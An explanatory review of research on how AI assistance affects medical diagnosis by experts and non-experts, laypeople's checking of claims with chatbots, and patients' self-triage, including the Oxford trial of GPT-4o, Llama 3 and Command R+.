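# Human-AI teams in medicine: when AI assistance helps non-experts and when it harms experts

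## What does it mean for AI assistance to help or harm?

Doctors, medical students and patients now take medical questions to AI systems, and experiments on how well this works seem to conflict. Some users do much better with an AI tool than without it, while others using the same kind of tool score lower than the tool alone. For example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians with access to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, did about as well as physicians without it and a good deal worse than GPT-4 alone.

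This research covers two kinds of tool. Image-reading software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, brain scan or colonoscopy video. Large language models, which learn from text to produce text, take a written description of a patient and reply with possible diagnoses or a treatment plan. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models. Some of the conflict between studies reflects real differences between users and between tasks, but a fair amount comes from the choice of baseline. "AI helped" can mean several things, depending on what the researchers compared the assisted person with.

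### The three conditions

To learn whether a person and an AI work well together, a study needs three scores on the same cases.

The unaided score comes from people working without AI, who may still use other resources. Goh and colleagues let their unaided physicians use Google and UpToDate, an online reference for clinicians, and ruled out only language models. The assisted score comes from people who have access to an AI's answers, whether or not they use them. Wu and colleagues gave generalist physicians a chat window with GPT-5.4, a much later OpenAI model, and some never used it. The physicians who used AI outscored the rest by a wider margin than the one between the assigned groups. But doctors who choose to open a tool may differ in other ways from doctors who don't, so only the comparison between the assigned groups is a fair experiment.

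The third score is the model's when it answers the same cases alone. This score still depends on the person who writes the prompt. Goh and colleagues refined their prompt over several rounds before running it three times on each case, while the physicians in the trial got no training in prompting. Part of any gap between the assisted physicians and the model may therefore come from differences in prompting.

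Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, name the two comparisons that matter most. Augmentation means that the assisted person's score, T, is higher than the unaided person's score, H (T > H). Synergy means that T is also higher than the score of the model alone, A (T > max(H, A)).

Medical informatics, the study of information systems in health care, developed around the idea that these systems should augment people's abilities. In 2009 Charles Friedman proposed what he called the field's "fundamental theorem": a person working in partnership with an information resource is better than the same person without it. This is an expectation rather than a proven result, but decision theory gives it some support. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an AI's information to a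 person as how much it lowers their expected loss, assuming they make the best possible use of what they know both with and without the AI's signal. This value cannot be negative, because the person could always ignore the AI. A perfect reasoner would therefore never do worse on average with access to the AI, but a real person can if they use its advice badly.

Friedman's theorem does not cover how the resource performs by itself. This mattered little when the resource was a textbook or a search engine, because neither could answer a case on its own. In *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) proposed a stronger version, in which a health system that keeps improving its human-AI collaboration "will outperform humans or AI alone". This version treats synergy as a theorem although it is still an open question, and the paper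 is a viewpoint article with no data of its own.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured effects in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone. In an October 2026 update restricted to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35. Both reviews mix very different participants and tasks, and results vary so much between experiments that the averages don't predict what will happen in a given clinic. It may be more telling that only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so the rest could show that AI helped people but not that the team did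 worse than the AI.

People and AI can achieve synergy, meaning that they do better together than either does alone. In one set of experiments that the 2024 review describes, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time unaided and 90% with an AI that scored 73% alone. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, with the same design, the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, but it scored 73% alone.

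### Three meanings of harm

An invented example shows how one result can count as both help and harm. A doctor diagnoses 100 cases and gets 70 right unaided and 80 right with AI. The model alone gets 90. Splitting the cases by whether the model was right gives this:

| | Unaided | Assisted | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cases the model gets right | 64 | 78 | 90 |
| 10 cases the model gets wrong | 6 | 2 | 0 |
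| All 100 cases | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The AI helps in the sense that the doctor correctly diagnoses ten more patients with it than without it. But the team still correctly diagnoses ten fewer patients than the model would alone, and on the ten cases where the model errs, the doctor gets only two right instead of the six they would have got unaided.

"Harm" in the literature can mean three things. In the plainest sense, the assisted person does worse overall than the same kind of person without assistance. Amin and colleagues call this impairment, and it is the most damaging finding for a tool because removing the tool would improve care. This does not happen in the example.

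When a human-AI team scores below the model alone, that counts as harm only if the alternative is to let the model answer by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. Where they don't, most people assume that the team should outperform both the person and the model, since otherwise one would just use the better of the two. Whether a ten-point shortfall is a serious loss or a hypothetical one therefore depends on whether someone thinks the model could be allowed to act alone.

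Some harm occurs only in cases where the AI errs. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The drop is alarming, but the researchers had deliberately packed the test set with AI errors. Such studies more or less have to do this, since an accurate tool makes too few mistakes to study. The case set in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* likewise included ten cases in which the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

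Judging the tool from a figure like this requires knowing how often the AI errs in ordinary use. Suppose the doctor in the table behaved the same way on each type of case, but the AI erred more often. The doctor would still do better with the AI than without it until it was wrong on about 28 cases in 100.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert here is someone trained in the task at hand, so a doctor is not an expert in every medical task. A family doctor reading a haematology case knows the vocabulary and the basic science, but has seen few such patients and has less to check an AI's answer against. For that case, the family doctor is a non-specialist, and is closer to a non-expert than the medical degree suggests.

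Unaided scores support this. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested 28 physicians at one hospital, seven at each of four levels, on five cases. Before seeing any AI output, fully qualified attending physicians from other specialties scored significantly below the haematologists, as did doctors just out of residency. The groups are tiny, but the direction is what one would expect. Seniority is also a poor proxy for expertise. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, AI support roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct treatment decision for junior non-specialists (odds ratio 3.96) and tripled them for senior ones (3.22), but expert stroke specialists showed no significant gain.

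Many studies of "physicians" are therefore studies of non-specialists. Wu and colleagues tested 101 board-certified generalists on cases drawn from electronic consultations, the written questions that generalists send to specialists. Even cardiologists can be non-specialists. The participants in *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024) were general cardiologists assessing patients for inherited heart disease, a subspecialty in which they had no training.

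### What the scores measure

The simplest measure is whether the final diagnosis is right. Many studies also give credit if the right condition appears anywhere in the differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions (often limited to three) that could explain the patient's signs. This scoring is more lenient when doctors use AI, because a doctor torn between the AI's suggestion and their own can list both.

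Goh and colleagues thought accuracy alone was too shallow a measure, so they also scored the reasoning. For each case, a physician named three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders gave one point for each plausible candidate and zero, one or two points each for the supporting findings, the opposing findings and the next steps. The final diagnosis was worth at most two points, so most of the points were for the explanation. Two graders marked every case without knowing which group it came from.

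A rubric like this detects lucky guesses, but it also rewards writing out the reasoning in full, which gives a language model an obvious advantage. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2024) that people who feel sure of a diagnosis may not "waste time or space" on writing out the steps. Some of the gap between doctors and the model on a reasoning rubric may come from these unwritten steps, which the total score cannot distinguish from worse reasoning.

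Management plans are harder to grade because several plans may be acceptable. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases by how far the benefit of each outweighed the harm. A respondent loses credit for recommending something harmful and also for leaving out something the patient needs. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems' advice, so a grader who looked only for false statements would have missed most of them.

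Percentages from different rubrics are not comparable, so only the differences within a study are very informative. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, physicians with GPT-4 earned 43.0% of the available points, about the same as GPT-4 alone (43.7%), so the low percentage does not by itself mean they did badly. Multiple-choice and short-answer accuracy still dominate the evaluation of medical language models, according to *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and researchers who use rubrics tend to write a new one for each study.

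Most of the cases are vignettes, written accounts that take the place of a live patient. Goh and colleagues used six, all from real patients and never published, so that they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. They also removed terms that hint at the diagnosis, replacing "livedo reticularis" with a purple, red, lacy rash. But a clinician has already interviewed and examined the patient in a vignette and decided which findings to include, so participants never have to notice that a patient is holding something back. This probably inflates the model's score when it works alone, because the hardest part of the job is already done. It distorts the comparison between assisted and unaided physicians less, because both groups read the same vignettes. Some newer studies are closer to clinical practice. The consultations that Wu and colleagues used lack context and include irrelevant detail,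 as real requests do, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* replaces the written case with an acted-out visit.

### How studies arrange the comparison

In a parallel-group trial, each person is randomly assigned to work either with or without the AI. Goh and colleagues put 25 physicians in each group. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but differences in skill between the groups still add noise. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of eight percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real benefit of three or four points.

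In a crossover study, each person works both with and without AI and so serves as their own comparison. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers each interpreted prostate scans from 30 patients, half with AI and half without, then read the same scans four weeks later with the conditions swapped. This gap, called a washout, gives readers time to forget the scans. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a washout of a month or more as common in radiology. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem of physicians remembering cases by giving each physician different cases with and without AI.

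Before-and-after studies, in which physicians answer, see the AI's suggestions, and may then revise, are cheaper but provide weaker evidence. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then went through the same cases again that day with a model's suggestions. They were not allowed to look anything up between rounds, which rules out outside research as an explanation for any improvement. But people sometimes do better on a second look at a problem, with or without AI, and separating that effect from the AI's would require a comparison group that took the second look without it.

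A washout period does not always make such a study a crossover, because doctors may still be shown their earlier answers. The general cardiologists assessing inherited heart disease waited two months before their second round, but then received their own earlier answers along with the AI's. In cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* lists four studies that let readers change their first answer immediately and others with gaps of a week to six months. When doctors revise an earlier answer, the experiment tests AI as a second opinion, and its results may not apply to doctors who see the AI's answer first.

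## Do chatbots help people without expertise to check claims?

Chatbots do help laypeople check claims, sometimes a great deal. How much they help depends on how often the chatbot is right and on what people would have used instead. Checking a claim is about the simplest task a layperson can bring to a chatbot, because the claim is already worded and the answer is usually yes or no. The user does not have to work out what to tell the chatbot, as people in an Oxford trial of symptom advice did. The experiments below tested laypeople, mostly recruited online. Some judged claims about health and others judged trivia or political news, but all of them, much like a patient reading about an unfamiliar drug, had little knowledge of their own to test the chatbot's answer against.

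### Explanations against search results

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half true and half false. The claims were hard because other crowdworkers had written them from Wikipedia to fool people. One group of 16 saw only the claim. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages chosen by a retrieval program, which stood in for a search engine. A third saw a verdict with a short explanation that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written from the same ten passages.

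People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

People were right 15 percentage points more often with the chatbot than with no help, but only one point more often than with ordinary reference material, a difference well within chance. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so its readers would have done slightly better by copying every verdict.

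Accuracy differed greatly between the claims that GPT-3.5 got right and those it got wrong, which the averages don't show. The table gives people's accuracy on both kinds of claim and includes two further groups of 16.

| What people saw | Claims the model got right | Claims the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
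| Model's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. The 35% figure is rough because it rests on only about 70 judgments by 16 people, but experiments with newer models have found similar results.

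### Two sides instead of one

Si and colleagues tried to reduce this over-reliance by having GPT-3.5 write arguments both for and against each claim. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the model's single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right. People now had to choose between two arguments, and the model could write a convincing one for the false side, in one case by inventing a baseball manager's place in the all-time rankings. Because the model's single explanations were right far more often than wrong, the losses outweighed the gains. Overall accuracy comes to roughly 69%, no better than reading the passages.

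A live debate gives people more information for judging a claim, because each side can attack the other's argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The 68 judges were laypeople, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, argued opposite sides for three rounds while the judge asked questions. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

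Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with the single adviser it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time by design, and no one would knowingly use a chatbot that unreliable, so it is more useful to separate the sessions by whether the adviser was right. Pooling the paper's figures this way, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. The final accuracies are very close to the 87% and 35% that Si and colleagues found with a different model and different claims.

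If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, hearing both sides of a debate would make them more accurate than hearing a single adviser only until that adviser was right about 70% of the time. Beyond that point, they would be more accurate with the single adviser. These numbers may not apply to ordinary chatbots, because an adviser told to defend a falsehood may argue differently from one that is wrong by mistake.

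Mainstream views did not protect judges from being misled. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, only 40% of judges with mainstream views kept it, compared with 61% of sceptical judges. Someone can believe that masks work in general without knowing whether a particular claim about cloth masks is true.

### When the chatbot has no clear answer

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment that found no benefit. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the headlines alone, with a ChatGPT fact check under each one, or with a button that revealed the check.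 The outcome was discernment, the proportion of true headlines a person believed minus the proportion of false ones.

Discernment in belief was 4.5 points lower among people who saw every check, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 0.3 points lower among those who had the button. Checks written by people, which the researchers added a year later, raised it by 18 points.

This result seems to arise because most of the possible improvement was on true headlines, where ChatGPT had little to offer. It correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four of them false and gave no clear verdict on the other 13. The human-written checks worked almost entirely by making people more willing to believe true headlines, and hardly changed belief in false ones. These checks also had an unfair advantage, since they were always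 correct and commented on the publisher's reputation. They show what a perfect check can do, but not much about whether people trust a human more than a machine.

DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT said it was unsure. The second result comes from only two headlines, but it is a problem for the common advice that chatbots should admit uncertainty, because some people may read "I can't tell" as "it could well be true".

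People who chose to open a check were also 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the difference, because people chose whether to open the check, as the physicians did with GPT-5.4. People may open a check because they already believe a headline and want it confirmed, and they may then ignore the answer.

The fact checks date from early 2023, and DeVerna told PsyPost that the ChatGPT version tested was "now outdated" (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*). That version also could not look anything up. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, which may be why it gave so little information about the true ones.

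### Newer systems and health questions

A newer system that could search for evidence did much better. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checking chatbot that retrieves professional fact checks and other web sources, and tested it on claims about public health, domestic politics and international relations. People who read its summary and verdict were right 84.0% of the time. Those who explored the evidence with it step by step, without a ready-made verdict, were right 83.5% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a control group who read unrelated news. The researchers randomly assigned people to the three groups, so the gain of about 25 points is strong evidence that the chatbot helped.

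The comparison with ordinary searching is weaker, so the 11-point advantage over searching is only a rough estimate. A further 321 people checked the claims on their own and scored 73.2%, but the researchers recruited them later and let them use any tool they normally would, so some may have asked a chatbot.

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared search results with and without an AI-written overview above them. Each of the 261 participants answered one of three health questions: whether melatonin helps with jet lag, whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, or whether traction helps with low back pain. Of those who saw only the search results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who also saw the overview.

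The researchers had instructed the model to give the wrong answer, so this 23-point fall shows the effect of a wrong overview, not the average effect of overviews. No group saw a correct overview. Participants could have discovered the error by opening the links below the overview, but the share who opened any fell from 85% to 64%. Those who saw the overview were about as confident in their answers as those who saw none.

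A third group had the same misleading overview plus a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but refused to answer the question. They scored 52.2%, which is closer to the misled group's score than to the 66% scored by people who simply searched. Bink and colleagues describe the result as matching the ordinary search page because the difference did not pass their strict test of significance. The coaching also took about three minutes per conversation, and only 42% of this group opened a search result. Several participants complained that they just wanted an answer.

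Using a chatbot does not appear to teach people to check claims for themselves. Ten days after the first session, Churina and colleagues asked participants to check new claims without a chatbot. Both groups that had used the chatbot scored about 60%, the same as people who had read unrelated news. People who had searched for themselves scored 77%, but fewer than half of them came back for the second session, compared with around 70% of the others. Those who returned may have been the most motivated.

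Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people for a month as they sorted real news items from fabricated ones. Talking to GPT-4o raised their accuracy by 21 points, though the researchers had first removed the items that the AI got wrong. When participants judged new items without the AI just after each session, their accuracy was 15 points lower in week four than at the start. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so boredom or tiredness could explain this fall. It is therefore better evidence that people failed to learn than that they lost a skill.

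### How accurate are the models themselves?

People mostly follow the chatbot, so its accuracy matters a great deal. In a later paper, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated these claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model applies each label to most of the claims that belong under it and to few that don't.

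Without any sources, standard models scored only 0.1 to 0.3. Versions built for step-by-step reasoning did little better. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a source. Given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best models reached about 0.9.

The low scores partly reflect a strict scale, which counts "Mostly true" as an error if PolitiFact chose "Half true". The high scores are even more misleading, because the model could usually find the answer in the summaries it received. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims the right summary was among the six provided. The high scores therefore show that models can use a good source when they have one, but not that they can check a claim nobody has checked before, which is when a layperson most needs help.

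Sources also helped GPT-3.5 in the simpler true-or-false task that Si and colleagues used. It was right 59.5% of the time without the Wikipedia passages and 78.0% with them. The models in both papers date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, particularly when they search well.

Even a 2024 model could be very accurate on short medical statements. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) gave GPT-4o 20 statements about matters such as side effects and which patients should not take a drug, and it agreed with three pharmacists on all of them. However, 20 textbook-like statements are an easy test, and the same paper describes a case that went less well.

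The researchers posed to GPT-4o as a 23-year-old woman who was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that is dangerous in pregnancy, and who thought she might be pregnant. One part of the reply advised her to stop the drug after a positive test, and another advised her to stop immediately. The pharmacists thought she should stop immediately and that the reply understated the importance of folic acid. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to fact-check the reply, it rated all 13 claims it found as true. When they asked it to look for contradictions, it missed the conflicting advice about when to stop. Checking claims one at a time can miss a mistake about urgency, which may matter most to the patient.

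### How large is the gain, and why do the errors come with it?

Si and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly how accurate a model must be to be worth using. If people kept responding to right and wrong explanations as they did in that experiment, explanations would be better than no help once the model was right on about 35% of claims, and better than reading the passages once it was right on about 70%. With a model that was right 95% of the time, readers would be about 84% accurate, some 24 points above no help and 7 points above reading the passages. Churina and colleagues found similar gains, of 25 and 11 points, with a better system.

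An accurate chatbot helps people check claims far better than they could by guessing. It helps much less when compared with searching for themselves, and a good part of that benefit is time saved. A more accurate model gives bad advice less often, but these experiments provide no evidence that it makes people better at spotting the bad advice that remains. They might even get worse at it if a long run of correct answers leads them to stop checking.

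Laypeople have some ability to tell good arguments from bad. When the single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment contradicted a judge, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time if the judge was wrong and 51% of the time if the judge was right. The reasons people gave Si and colleagues help to explain why wrong advice succeeds so often. Many found ChatGPT's explanations convincing because they quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

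When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself, which a reader can notice without expertise. Readers can't catch a consistent wrong answer this way, and newer models presumably contradict themselves less often. Personal knowledge was not much of a safeguard either. When people rejected a correct explanation, they were relying on their own knowledge or a guess nearly half the time. One participant trusted a memory of a tour of Alcatraz over a correct answer about the prison.

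One way around the problem is to have people check only the claims that the model is likely to get wrong, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tests AI assistance on such claims. Showing people the evidence next to the verdict seems to be less effective. On claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people were right 54% of the time when they had only the Wikipedia passages, and 43% of the time when they also had the model's explanation. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a confident wrong answer can mislead people even when they have the evidence to check it in front of them.

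## Do chatbots help patients to judge their own symptoms?

Chatbots have so far done little to help laypeople work out what is wrong with them or how urgently they need care. In an Oxford trial published in 2026, people who used a chatbot chose the right kind of care about as often as people without one, and they were worse at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms. Yet the same chatbots named such a condition almost every time when researchers gave them the written case.

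Many people already use chatbots to help judge their symptoms. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice that language models give patients, cites an American survey by the health-policy organisation KFF. Among people who used AI for health information, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Participants read a medical scenario, imagined being the patient, and decided what to do. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and included gallstones, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung.

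For each scenario, participants chose one of five dispositions (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance) and named every medical condition they considered relevant. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right disposition. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants got credit if they named at least one condition from the four doctors' combined list.

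Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave every scenario directly to each model 60 times.

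| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition: came up in the user's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition: in the user's answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Right disposition: model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right disposition: in the user's answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

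The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the models named relevant conditions far less often. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a control score of roughly 40% to 50%. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions on the doctors' lists. The paper's abstract describes chatbot users as "no better than the control group", which somewhat understates the result on naming conditions.

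The groups did not differ significantly on disposition. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The low accuracy was partly due to the models. Always copying the model's own answer would have been right only 56% of the time, a gain of about 13 points. The potential gain in identifying conditions was much larger, but participants achieved none of it.

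### Where the information went

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. The models identified one 26 percentage points more often when given the written scenario, so part of the loss occurred before the chatbot made its suggestions. At least 34 more points were lost afterwards, because participants saw a relevant condition but did not include it in their answer.

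Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either because the chatbot asked or unprompted. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

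These participants had just read a full account of the case, so they had the facts. But the scenarios also included details irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the patient's degree subject, and people without medical training had to guess which facts to pass on.

Two conversations with GPT-4o show how much its advice can depend on one detail. Both participants were describing a scenario in which a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache, caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

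Only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor would have asked about it. Bean and colleagues treat the pair as an example of inconsistency because the two messages were so similar, but the messages differed on this important symptom. The other participant left it out, but GPT-4o's advice was still poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

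The chatbots made other mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, "Saudi Arabia" in one and "pre-eclampsia" in the other, instead of the symptoms. One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended the Australian emergency line.

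Several users mainly asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, and so learned little about other possible causes. Others did well. For example, when Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

The larger loss came after the chatbot had made its suggestions, and is a case of under-reliance. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the lists, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

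This looks like the opposite of what happened when laypeople checked claims, where they tended to follow the chatbot even when it was wrong. The difference is probably because a fact-checking chatbot gives one verdict, which the user can accept, whereas a symptom chatbot offers several possible conditions. Someone with no medical knowledge has little basis for choosing between them. Two participants relied instead on how the chatbot came across, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

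The scoring may exaggerate this loss. Participants could list as many conditions as they liked without penalty, so anyone who copied everything the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%. Most people listed one. Some may have known that other conditions were possible but listed only the most likely, which is reasonable but lowers their score under this rule. The rule also raises the score of a model that replies with a long list. It doesn't help to explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, since both groups were scored the same way.

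Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they were no better at choosing the right level of care and worse at identifying relevant conditions. Nobody told them their scores, and patients at home often have no quick way to find out whether they judged their symptoms correctly.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

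Developers usually test medical models on exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. Their exam scores were higher than their users' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. A model's exam score on a topic was largely unrelated to how well its users did on that topic.

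Exam questions test whether a model knows the medicine, and these models did. But as in a vignette, someone has already picked out the relevant findings, and nobody has to understand the answer and act on it. The Oxford participants lost information at both of these steps.

Simulated patients were a more promising substitute because they can hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to act like someone with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, both well above the human scores. They also varied much less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

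A language model told to simulate a patient with no medical knowledge has still learned which symptoms occur together, and it probably reports the relevant ones more reliably than a person would. Its simulated patients also behave much alike, whereas real users vary widely. Some type only one line, and one participant withheld a symptom to test the chatbot.

Scores from simulated patients were only weakly related to human scores on disposition, and showed no relationship on conditions. These estimates are very uncertain because there were just ten scenarios per model, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The evidence that simulated patients overestimated human performance is much stronger. A developer who relied on them would have expected people to name a relevant condition almost twice as often as they did.

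### How far the result carries

All three models were old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, and later ones are better at judging urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three newer models on written respiratory cases, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level of urgency in 77.3% of its responses and recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched the reference in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. The cases differed from the Oxford ones, so these scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 64.7%, but users would have more to gain from a model as accurate as ChatGPT-5.5 when deciding how urgently to seek care.

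Better medical knowledge in the model can do little to help users identify their condition. The 2024 models, on their own, already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, yet their users did worse than people who used a search engine. A newer model would have to get more information from users or explain its suggestions better. Newer models may well do both, but as Bean and colleagues point out, this needs to be tested with real users.

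A consumer health product can also give bad advice when the user makes no mistakes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases under 16 conditions. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but in 52% of all emergency cases it recommended care that was not urgent enough. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

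The same test found that irrelevant remarks, of the kind a worried person might add to a message, can change the advice. When the case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases were almost 12 times as high, though the confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 37. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

OpenAI objected that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, not for assessing a single message, as Digital Health Insights reported. The researchers replied that a tool which underestimates urgency when it has a clear, complete description is unlikely to do better with the muddled ones that patients give. The reply is persuasive for cases where the description contained everything needed to recognise an emergency. It is weaker for the rest, because the tool could not ask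 follow-up questions in this test, and good ones could add missing facts.

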